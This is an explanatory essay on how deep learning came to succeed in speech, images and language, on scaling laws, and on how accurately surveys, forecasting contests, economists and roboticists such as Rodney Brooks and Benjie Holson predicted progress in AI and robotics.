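# Predicting where deep learning will work next, and why success in speech, images and language did not settle robotics

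## How did neural networks come to work on speech, images and language?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network with many layers. Since about 2009 it has displaced older methods in one domain after another. A domain here is a family of tasks that share a kind of input, a kind of output and a measure of success. In speech recognition, the input is sound, the output is text, and the measure is the share of words transcribed incorrectly. Speech was the first large domain where deep learning replaced older methods, followed by object recognition in photographs in 2012 and language, in steps, between 2014 and 2020. Researchers tried much the same methods on robots during those years, with less success.

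Many specialists did not expect the successes to come in this order, and some did not expect the method to work at all. Whether the next success is any easier to predict depends on what made the earlier ones possible.

### Before 2009

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer below, multiplies each of them by a number (its weight), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. For the networks that first did well on speech, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, write the rule as

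x = b + Σ yᵢwᵢ  and  y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where the yᵢ are the outputs from below, the wᵢ are the weights, b is the constant, and y, always between 0 and 1, is what the unit passes on.

One such unit can do very little, and the network's power comes from stacking units in layers. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who kept working on these networks while they were out of fashion, likes to explain the layers with the example of recognizing a bird (retold in *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, Parloff, 2016). The first layer responds to edges, where dark meets bright. The next responds to corners where two edges meet, such as the tip of a beak, and a later one responds to edges that form a circle, such as a head. A unit near the top responds when a beak-like corner and a head-like circle appear together.

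Training produces these detectors, so nobody has to write them by hand. The program runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, then works from the top layer down and computes for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a single round changes little, and a network becomes accurate by going through thousands to trillions of examples. When the answer is one of several categories, the network gives each category a probability, and the usual error to reduce is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct one. This error, called the loss, is zero when p is 1 and climbs steeply as p approaches zero.

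A network with millions of weights can score perfectly on its training examples by fitting accidental features of them, a failure called overfitting. The goal is generalisation, which means doing well on cases outside the training data, and researchers measure it by keeping some cases back for a test. The test is easier than it sounds, because the held-back cases usually come from the training distribution, the same range of recordings or photographs as the examples. Nearly all the famous error rates in speech and images come from tests of this kind. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, call the assumption that new cases will come from the training distribution unrealistic, and note that performance tends to drop when a system leaves the laboratory.

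Neural networks were already decades old by 2009. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the Perceptron, a one-layer network that learned after 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which backed the project, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see and write. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues published the paper that made backpropagation popular, and in the 1990s banks used a neural network to read the digits on cheques. Most researchers then moved to other methods, which worked better on the computers of the time.

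Jeff Dean, who later led Google's deep learning project, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training a neural network with 64 processors instead of one. He believed that the method needed only more computing power, but he greatly underestimated how much. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2021), he puts the shortfall at about a million times. Ordinary progress in chips had made up the difference by about 2008. Graphics processors, built for video games, helped further, and one group measured speed-ups of up to 72.6 times over the best version on an ordinary processor. The method had also lacked labelled examples. For some twenty years, then, nobody could have told from test results whether the method didn't work or only lacked computing power and data.

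### Speech, 2009 to 2012

Older speech recognisers had two main parts. A hidden Markov model, a statistical description of how one sound follows another, handled order and timing. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the typical values of each sound as a set of overlapping bell curves, scored how well a short slice of the recording matched each candidate sound. Engineers first reduced the sound wave to a few dozen numbers per slice, and choosing those numbers took much expertise. Decades of tuning had made the combination hard to beat. Some twenty years earlier, researchers had tried replacing the mixture models with neural networks that had a single inner layer, but the gains were too small for the field to switch.

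In 2009 two graduate students, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, working with Hinton, trained networks with up to eight inner layers on TIMIT, a small standard collection of recorded sentences. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the result as only slightly better than that of the best competing system. It interested Microsoft's researchers because the two systems made very different mistakes, which suggested that the network had strengths of its own. Hinton and colleagues caution that gains on TIMIT do not always carry over to tasks with large vocabularies and uncontrolled recordings.

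This time, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixtures with deep networks and kept the hidden Markov model. The table gives the error rates that Hinton and colleagues collected.

| Task | Training speech for the network | Error, older method | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
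| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% (with far more speech) | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |

Even within one domain, the networks removed between 7% and 33% of the errors, depending on the task.

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported the largest gain, on Switchboard, a public collection of transcribed phone conversations. With 309 hours of speech, the network reached about the same error rate as the older method did with 2,000 hours and several passes over each recording (18.6%). Intermediate versions show where the improvement came from. A network with one inner layer that took in a single slice of sound had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the mixture model. Adding the five slices on either side lowered this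 to 25.7%. Spreading the same number of weights over seven inner layers lowered it to 19.6%, and more accurate labels for the training slices accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Those labels came from the older system, which had lined up each transcript with its recording.

Pretraining seemed essential at the time, because transcribed speech was scarce and a deep network has many weights to set. In pretraining, each layer in turn learned to model the structure of the sound without any labels. Researchers then fine-tuned the whole network, training it in the ordinary way on the labelled slices. (The two terms have since widened. Pretraining now means training first on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning means training afterwards on a smaller one for a particular task.) In speech, pretraining turned out to matter little once labels were plentiful. It reduced the Switchboard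 error by less than one percentage point. On Bing voice search, extra unlabelled speech raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of labelled speech raised it to 71.7%.

Peter Lee of Microsoft Research told Parloff that his colleagues were shocked when the first prototypes showed improvements of more than 30%. Microsoft put deep networks into its speech products in 2011, and Google did the same in 2012. By the end of 2016, the best system made slightly fewer mistakes on Switchboard than human transcribers, who got about 5.9% of the words wrong. On CallHome, another set of phone calls, the transcribers got 11.3% wrong, so the error rate that counts as "human level" depends on the kind of recording.

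### Images, 2012

Computer vision researchers in those years wrote programs to pick out the image features they judged informative, then trained a fairly simple classifier on the result. Most thought that vision systems had to be designed by hand in this way, and assumed that a neural network would never learn to recognize objects simply from pictures and the names of the things in them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

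The ImageNet dataset made it possible to test that belief. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, started it in 2007 with images from the web, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled them. It grew to over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories, while earlier labelled collections had held tens of thousands of images. From 2010, an annual contest used a subset with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. An entry could name five categories for each test image and got it wrong only if none of the five was correct.

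Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a convolutional network. Each unit in its early layers sees only a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply at every position, so a detector learned in one part of the image works everywhere else. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same pattern can appear anywhere, and it greatly reduces the number of weights. LeCun had worked on such networks since the 1980s. Krizhevsky's network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards.

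Even 1.2 million images were too few to keep a network of that size from overfitting. The three researchers cut shifted and mirrored patches out of each picture, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. In two of the layers, they also switched off a random half of the units at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular others. They replaced the S-shaped curve inside each unit with max(0, x), which outputs the unit's total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks with this simpler function trained several times faster.

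Their error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 16.4%, which leaves out two networks in the winning entry that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet.) The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and then to 3.57% in 2015, which was below a trained human's error of about 5%. In 2017 it was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) compares entries from 2010 to 2014 that used only the contest's own images. Their error dropped from 28.2% to 6.7% while the training set stayed the same size, so more data does not explain the early part of the fall. Error fell more slowly over the same period, from 42.5% to 25.3%, when entries also had to mark where the object was in the picture.

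The vision researchers who heard the 2012 result at a workshop in Florence were impressed but disagreed about how widely it would apply. Some questioned whether a network that names the main object in a picture would help to find every object in a crowded one, and whether other groups could reproduce the result, since training might settle on a poor set of weights. These doubts were reasonable and lasted a year or two. By 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted the same network to object detection and had the best results on one of the field's established tests.

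These advances involved two kinds of transfer, one of methods and one of what a network had already learned. Image recognition took its kind of model, training procedure and type of chip from speech recognition, but the image network reused nothing that a network had learned from sound, and it needed a million labels of its own. Girshick's detector also reused learned knowledge, since it started with weights trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for a different task on a much smaller set of pictures. In 2012, researchers in a new domain could hope to reuse the method at most.

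### Language, 2014 to 2020

Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury expected in 2013 that the lessons from speech would be relevant to language processing. This was still a forecast at the end of 2015, when RE•WORK (2015), a company that runs conferences on artificial intelligence, asked leading researchers what the next five years would bring. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley listed "figuring out how to make deep learning outperform current approaches" to language, which implies that it did not yet do so in general. Ian Goodfellow of Google expected neural networks to become the standard solution in both language and robotics. Charlie Tang of Toronto named text alongside video and medical imaging.

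Several of the people RE•WORK asked placed their hopes in learning without labels. Some of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error against a score. Another candidate was unsupervised learning, the search for patterns in unlabelled data, but there was little evidence for it. Parloff wrote in September 2016 that almost every deep-learning product on the market still depended on labelled data and that nobody had solved unsupervised learning. The best-known attempt, at Google in 2012, ran 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube through a network on 1,000 computers. One unit came to respond to cats and another to human faces, but none responded strongly to cars, and the researchers could not name what many of the units responded to.

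The cautious side had good grounds in the test records as of January 2017. Scores broke clearly from their earlier trend when deep learning arrived in speech in 2011 and in images in 2012, but there was generally no such break in language. Question-answering scores had been rising for years, and the neural networks that entered in 2014 brought no jump over the best systems of 2013. The best program for deciding whether one paragraph paraphrases another used matrix factorisation, an older technique. Programs without any deep learning had improved steadily on word analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance test, until they did about as well as the average applicant. A reader could reasonably have concluded from these records that deep learning is well suited to sensory input such as sound and light but has no special advantage with symbols.

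The advantage of neural networks was at first less clear in translation. Older statistical systems counted how often short phrases in two languages matched in a large body of translated text, then assembled the most probable sentence. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) instead used one network to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers and another to write out the translation word by word. Its English-to-French translations scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A phrase-based system scored 33.3, so the gain was much smaller than on ImageNet. When Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, human judges rated the new output 60% to 87% better, but BLEU scores showed no clear jump. The lack of a clear break in language may therefore be partly due to how translation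 was measured.

The design that settled the matter was the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central step is attention. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. It multiplies the query of one word with the key of every word in the passage to get a set of match scores, rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to 1, and uses them to average the values:

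output = Σ aᵢvᵢ,  with aᵢ proportional to e^(q·kᵢ).

Bengio and colleagues describe a translation program that, to produce each word, draws on the corresponding words of the original, wherever they are in the sentence. The transformer does this calculation for all words at once rather than one by one, which suits graphics processors. Trained on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, it scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems.

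Translation models still needed a human translation for every training example. The larger change came when researchers trained transformers to predict missing words or the next word in plain text. The text itself contains the right answers. Construction Physics, a newsletter on technology and industry, describes how one passage yields many examples, because the program can give the model different portions of it and have it predict what follows each one. By comparison, a person has to assign each ImageNet label, which carries at most about 10 bits of information because it picks one category out of a thousand. Training on plain text achieved the learning without labels that had looked so remote in 2016, and it used the same process of guessing and correction as earlier methods.

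At first, researchers pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task, as Google did with BERT in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, largely did without fine-tuning. It had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them from the internet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 by including a few worked examples in the input, without changing the weights. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its error was about 14%, compared with 32% for the best earlier model. Results on other tests were uneven, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Still, one model could now translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic after a single course of training, which was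 a larger transfer of knowledge than had been achieved in speech or vision.

### Scaling laws

A hundredfold increase in the size of a model is an expensive bet, and OpenAI had some reason to expect a return. A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's error falls as data, model size or computation grows. The usual form is a power law,

E(n) = a · n^(−b),

where n is the amount of training data, E is the error on the test, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Every doubling of n multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the curve becomes a straight line, and b is its steepness.

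In the Bing figures, going from 24 to 48 hours of labelled speech cut the share of wrong sentences from 30.4% to 28.3%, a factor of 0.93, which corresponds to b = 0.10. If the error kept falling at that rate, halving it would take about 820 times the original speech, or nearly 20,000 hours. Two points cannot establish a power law, so this calculation only illustrates how improvement can be predictable and still require a great deal of data when b is small.

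In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu trained models on growing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power law of the amount of data, though the steepness differed between domains. Within a domain, a better network design lowered the error at every data size but seemed to leave the steepness unchanged. The curves suggested that language improved with data in the same way as images and speech, only at a different rate. They were a better guide to the next three years than the test records, which had shown nothing special about language less than a year earlier.

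In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss in predicting the next word fell as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the computation used. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for data was about 0.095, so doubling the text reduces the loss by about 6% if the model is large enough to use it. Nobody can predict from a lower loss alone which new tasks a model will be able to do, and the exponent for a new domain has to be measured by experiment.

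People already disagreed in 2020 about how much to conclude from this. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Construction Physics quotes, took GPT-3 as evidence for a general "scaling hypothesis", which holds that simple units and simple learning rules become intelligent given enough varied experience and computing power. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, held a similar view, that one recipe works in all domains. Bengio and colleagues accepted that scale would greatly improve existing systems but thought it would not fix their basic deficiencies. The systems needed too many examples, coped badly with cases outside the training distribution, and had made little progress on tasks that people solve by a deliberate sequence of steps.

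As of late 2026, language models do programming work that takes a skilled person many hours, and they have produced proofs in research mathematics, so the last item on that list now looks wrong. Developers also train these models with a good deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, so it is debatable how much of this success is due to scale.

Goodfellow had named two domains in 2015, and by 2020 he was right about language. A robot can learn in the same two ways as a language model, by reinforcement learning or by imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Predicting the next word of a human text is close to imitation learning. The demonstrations for GPT-3 were already online because people had written them for their own reasons, but there is no comparable public stock of recorded robot movements. Speech, images and language each looked resistant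 until the examples and computing power were available, and it is unclear whether the next domain will follow the same pattern.

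## How well have experts predicted which tasks would come next?

Goodfellow was right about one of the two domains he named in 2015, which could easily be luck. A fairer test would use many experts who predicted when AI would be able to do clearly described tasks. Several such records exist, and the most useful early one dates from mid-2016, when deep learning had taken over speech and images but not clearly language.

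### The 2016 survey, task by task

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before the survey. They estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, called milestones, and when it could take over whole occupations such as truck driving. Each milestone went to a random group of 24 to 52 respondents.

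Nobody gave just one date. Some respondents named the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of becoming feasible, while others gave their probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the task will be feasible within t years. They then averaged the curves of all N respondents,

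F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t),

and took as the median forecast the time at which F(t) reaches 0.5. This is the date by which the group as a whole gave even odds. The table adds the medians to 2016 and sets them beside the position in October 2026. Some entries in the last column are judgements, because nobody runs an official test for most of these tasks.

| Task | Median forecast | Position in October 2026 |
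|---|---|---|
| *Language, code and mathematics* | | |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met, probably by 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in clear Python code | 2024 | Met by about 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | No known case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Met on a past paper in 2025 |
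| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, unaided | 2059 | Open to dispute |
| *Games* | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Never entered, but beat professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | Came close in 2019 |
| *Physical tasks* | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but not clearly to this standard |
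| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | No known case |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Driverless on a few routes |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | Probably met in 2026 |

The forecasts for everyday language tasks were at most a few years too late. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a decent school essay about three years before the median forecast date. The forecast for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best human entrant scored 90.

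The two game forecasts were roughly right. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals in six-player games. That year AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, outranked 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players, though it was never shown to beat the best of them half the time.

Laundry folding had the earliest forecast date of any physical task, and was expected even before translation. Robots now fold shirts and towels, but matching a shop employee's speed and quality is a demanding standard. By contrast, the forecast for running was too late. A humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, as Scientific American reports, and at this year's robot games two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt. The best time was 9.39 seconds, according to Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland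 University of Technology. The milestone distance, five kilometres, lies between those two, so robots have probably reached it about two years ahead of the forecast. The forecast date for truck driving has not yet arrived. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs on a Texas motorway in 2025, but these cover only a small part of what truck drivers do.

### What a median date can show

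The rows of the table can't be marked right or wrong, because they give median dates. A group that gives laundry folding a 50% chance of happening by 2022 thinks it is just as likely not to happen by then. The usual way to score a probability p is the squared error (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For p = 0.5, the score is 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved by the median date.

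If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about half of a large set of tasks should arrive before their median dates and half after. This check works best when the tasks are independent, and these are not. One kind of model made translation, essays and Python code possible within a few years, so those three early arrivals are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

The order of the dates is more informative. The respondents as a group expected laundry folding after 5.6 years, translation after 8, essays after 9.6 and the Putnam after 33.8, yet laundry folding is the only one of the four still in doubt. A general underestimate of the field's pace can't explain this, because every task would then have come early and in roughly the predicted order. The gap between laundry and translation is small compared with the spread of opinion, but the gap between laundry and the Putnam is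 not.

The wording of a question can move a predicted date by much more than the few years at stake for most of these tasks. In the same survey, the median was 45 years for machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 122 years for them to be able to do every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two answers should be close. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents asked to name a year for each given probability put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years ahead, while those asked to name a probability for each given year put it 34 years ahead.

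Vague definitions also make it hard to decide whether a task has been done. The history essay had to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text. A language model's essay passes such a check easily but may fail newer programs that look for machine-written text. The survey also asked about beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol, and a laboratory with plenty of computing power has little reason to train under that limit. The 2023 questionnaire counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to", so a task that nobody attempts could be feasible without anyone knowing.

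Forecasters can find it hard to judge whether even their own predictions came true, as an example from mathematics research shows. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores a forecaster's own predictions from mid-January of that year, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. Within months, after news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, she concluded that this prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. The 2016 milestone is even stricter, because the system must work routinely and without help, and must choose the theorems itself.

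Specialists' forecasts still did not match what followed, even after they had seen GPT-4. The 2023 respondents placed 21 of the 32 tasks earlier than a similar group had in 2022 and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems by about 2045, which was 14 years sooner than the 2016 forecast and already looks late. They also still gave laundry folding at least a 50% chance within ten years, although the first median date forecast for it had passed.

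### Forecasts of test scores

A test score leaves less room for argument about whether a task is done. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a prize of $5,000 for each of four tests. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on each test by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first test, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems, and the second, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The third measured how well systems recognise what happens in short videos. The fourth measured accuracy on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. These images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories.

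| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected it to reach about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found that forecast surprisingly high, but a model almost reached 52% three years early. Progress was slower than forecast only on adversarial images. A system can therefore become more accurate on ordinary cases faster than people expect and still be easy to fool.

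The size of the MATH error depended on a coincidence of timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematics, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts closed. If Google had published a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, accuracy on a single date is a poor measure of a forecaster's understanding.

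Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which were both well inside his expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than him, but the Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. A year earlier Steinhardt had thought that AI experts were worse at forecasting than general forecasters. He now thought that he had been judging the experts by casual conversations, and that they give better forecasts when they write down numbers and have some reason to get them right.

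The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 whose participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of forecasting on general questions. When the institute scored the short-term questions in 2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate across all subjects, but both had underestimated AI progress. On questions about the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, a reading test and the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

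More recent forecasts of this kind have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions for 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasts were for about a year ahead, in domains where scores were already rising, which is much easier than predicting in 2016 which domain would come next.

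Test scores of this kind are weak evidence about physical work. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same specialists repeatedly and includes some questions about physical outcomes. In its first published results, from late 2025, the median expert expected driverless cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from about 0.3% at the end of 2024. That is a roughly seventyfold rise in six years. The outcome depends on how well the cars drive, but also on regulators, the supply of vehicles and the cost of support staff. Nobody can score the forecast for another four years.

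### What economists thought was safe

Economists studied the same question because wages depend partly on what machines cannot do. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a computer can take over a task only if a programmer can write down the rules for it. They therefore considered bookkeeping exposed to automation, and legal writing, medical diagnosis and truck driving largely safe. In a 2004 book, Levy and Murnane wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so many things at once that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules.

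The rule was based on what programmers could specify, and it described the software of its time well. It failed because deep learning doesn't need anyone to write out the steps of a task. The rule couldn't be used to predict this, or to predict that deep learning would succeed at language before driving, since both were equally hard to specify.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford accepted that machine learning had weakened the old rule and looked instead for abilities that would remain difficult to automate. They settled on three: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to nine features from a government database, such as finger dexterity,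 originality and negotiation, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Jobs with a probability above 70% made up 47% of American employment.

Their estimate was just under 4% for writers and authors, about 8% for graphic designers and 79% for drivers of heavy trucks. Within ten years, programs were producing serviceable prose and illustrations in seconds, while nearly every truck still had a driver. This doesn't refute the estimates, which concern whole occupations and have no firm date. Authors still have jobs, and truck driving may yet be automated. But they placed creative work among the safest because they thought originality would be hard to automate, and that difficulty did not prevent programs from doing routine commercial writing and illustration. Their point about handling objects has held up much better.

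### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT who began building humanoid robots in 1992 and later sold thousands of them to factories, has kept the most persistent record of predictions in robotics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he takes to mean not before 2050. The table shows some of his verdicts from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

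| Prediction of 2018 | Date | His verdict at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in a large US city | No earlier than 2032 | Something that looks like this exists, but people help the cars remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Five cities so far, so unlikely before then |
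| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | No earlier than 2025 | Nothing yet |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that gets around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 | Nothing yet that can manage even one step |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. He also lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none of them has come true.

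His record is good partly because of how he worded the predictions. "No earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the thing arrives sooner, so anyone who expects slow progress can play it safe by choosing a distant year. The wording also hides the error of expecting something too early, since the prediction would still be formally correct if the robot first appeared in 2060. Predictions with a "by" date are riskier, and he added "I hope!" to the one that predicts dexterous hands by 2040.

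He also scores his own predictions, which matters most for taxis. Waymo, Google's sister company, offers rides in San Francisco that feel to a passenger like the service he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. By that standard he was about eight years too pessimistic. He replies that the promise was a car that needs no human help, whereas remote staff help Waymo's cars when the software is uncertain. The companies do not publish how often this happens. Both readings are defensible, so the best-known prediction on his list can be counted as either right or wrong.

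Brooks used his long experience of how fast ideas spread to predict that the next big thing would arrive from 2023 onwards, and he said that the key idea would already be in print. He was right on both counts, since the transformer paper had appeared in 2017. But he did not foresee that the breakthrough would be in language, and as late as the start of 2023 he thought it might be a combination of neural networks with symbolic logic.

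He predicts that, up to 2036, robots ready for real use will remain "pathetic" in dexterity compared with human hands. He thinks current projects collect the wrong data and try to learn the wrong thing. He also warns against reading too much into spectacular feats such as the half-marathon. When asked about the race, he told Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly assume it has the general competence of a human who could do the same.

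### Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympic Games

In the other well-documented robotics case, the forecaster was too cautious. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, tired of robots that box and dance, set 15 household tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (Holson, 2025). He divided them into five groups, each with a bronze, silver and gold medal. The tasks include opening doors, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own. Holson demonstrated the tasks himself, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as he had.

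Holson chose the tasks to be slightly too hard for the methods he saw working. Those methods were forms of imitation learning in which a person records demonstrations by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation) through a short activity hundreds of times. He listed their weaknesses as no sense of force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of only one to three centimetres. Folding a towel requires none of the missing abilities, which is why laundry videos had become common. He assumed that tasks with keys and peanut butter would require some of them.

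He expected companies to win some bronze medals within a month or two and the silver and gold ones over the following six months, though he thought the most difficult would take a year to a year and a half. For one gold task, hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, he allowed three to ten years. IHMC Robotics, a research group, won the first bronze by mid-October, for a door with a round knob. On 22 December the company Physical Intelligence published videos of most of the rest.

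Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 tasks. That count seems to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes this as a rule violation and does not claim it as a success. The company started with a model it had already trained on many robot tasks and fine-tuned it for each new one, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. An ordinary image-and-text model given the same fine-tuning but no earlier robot training completed none of the tasks.

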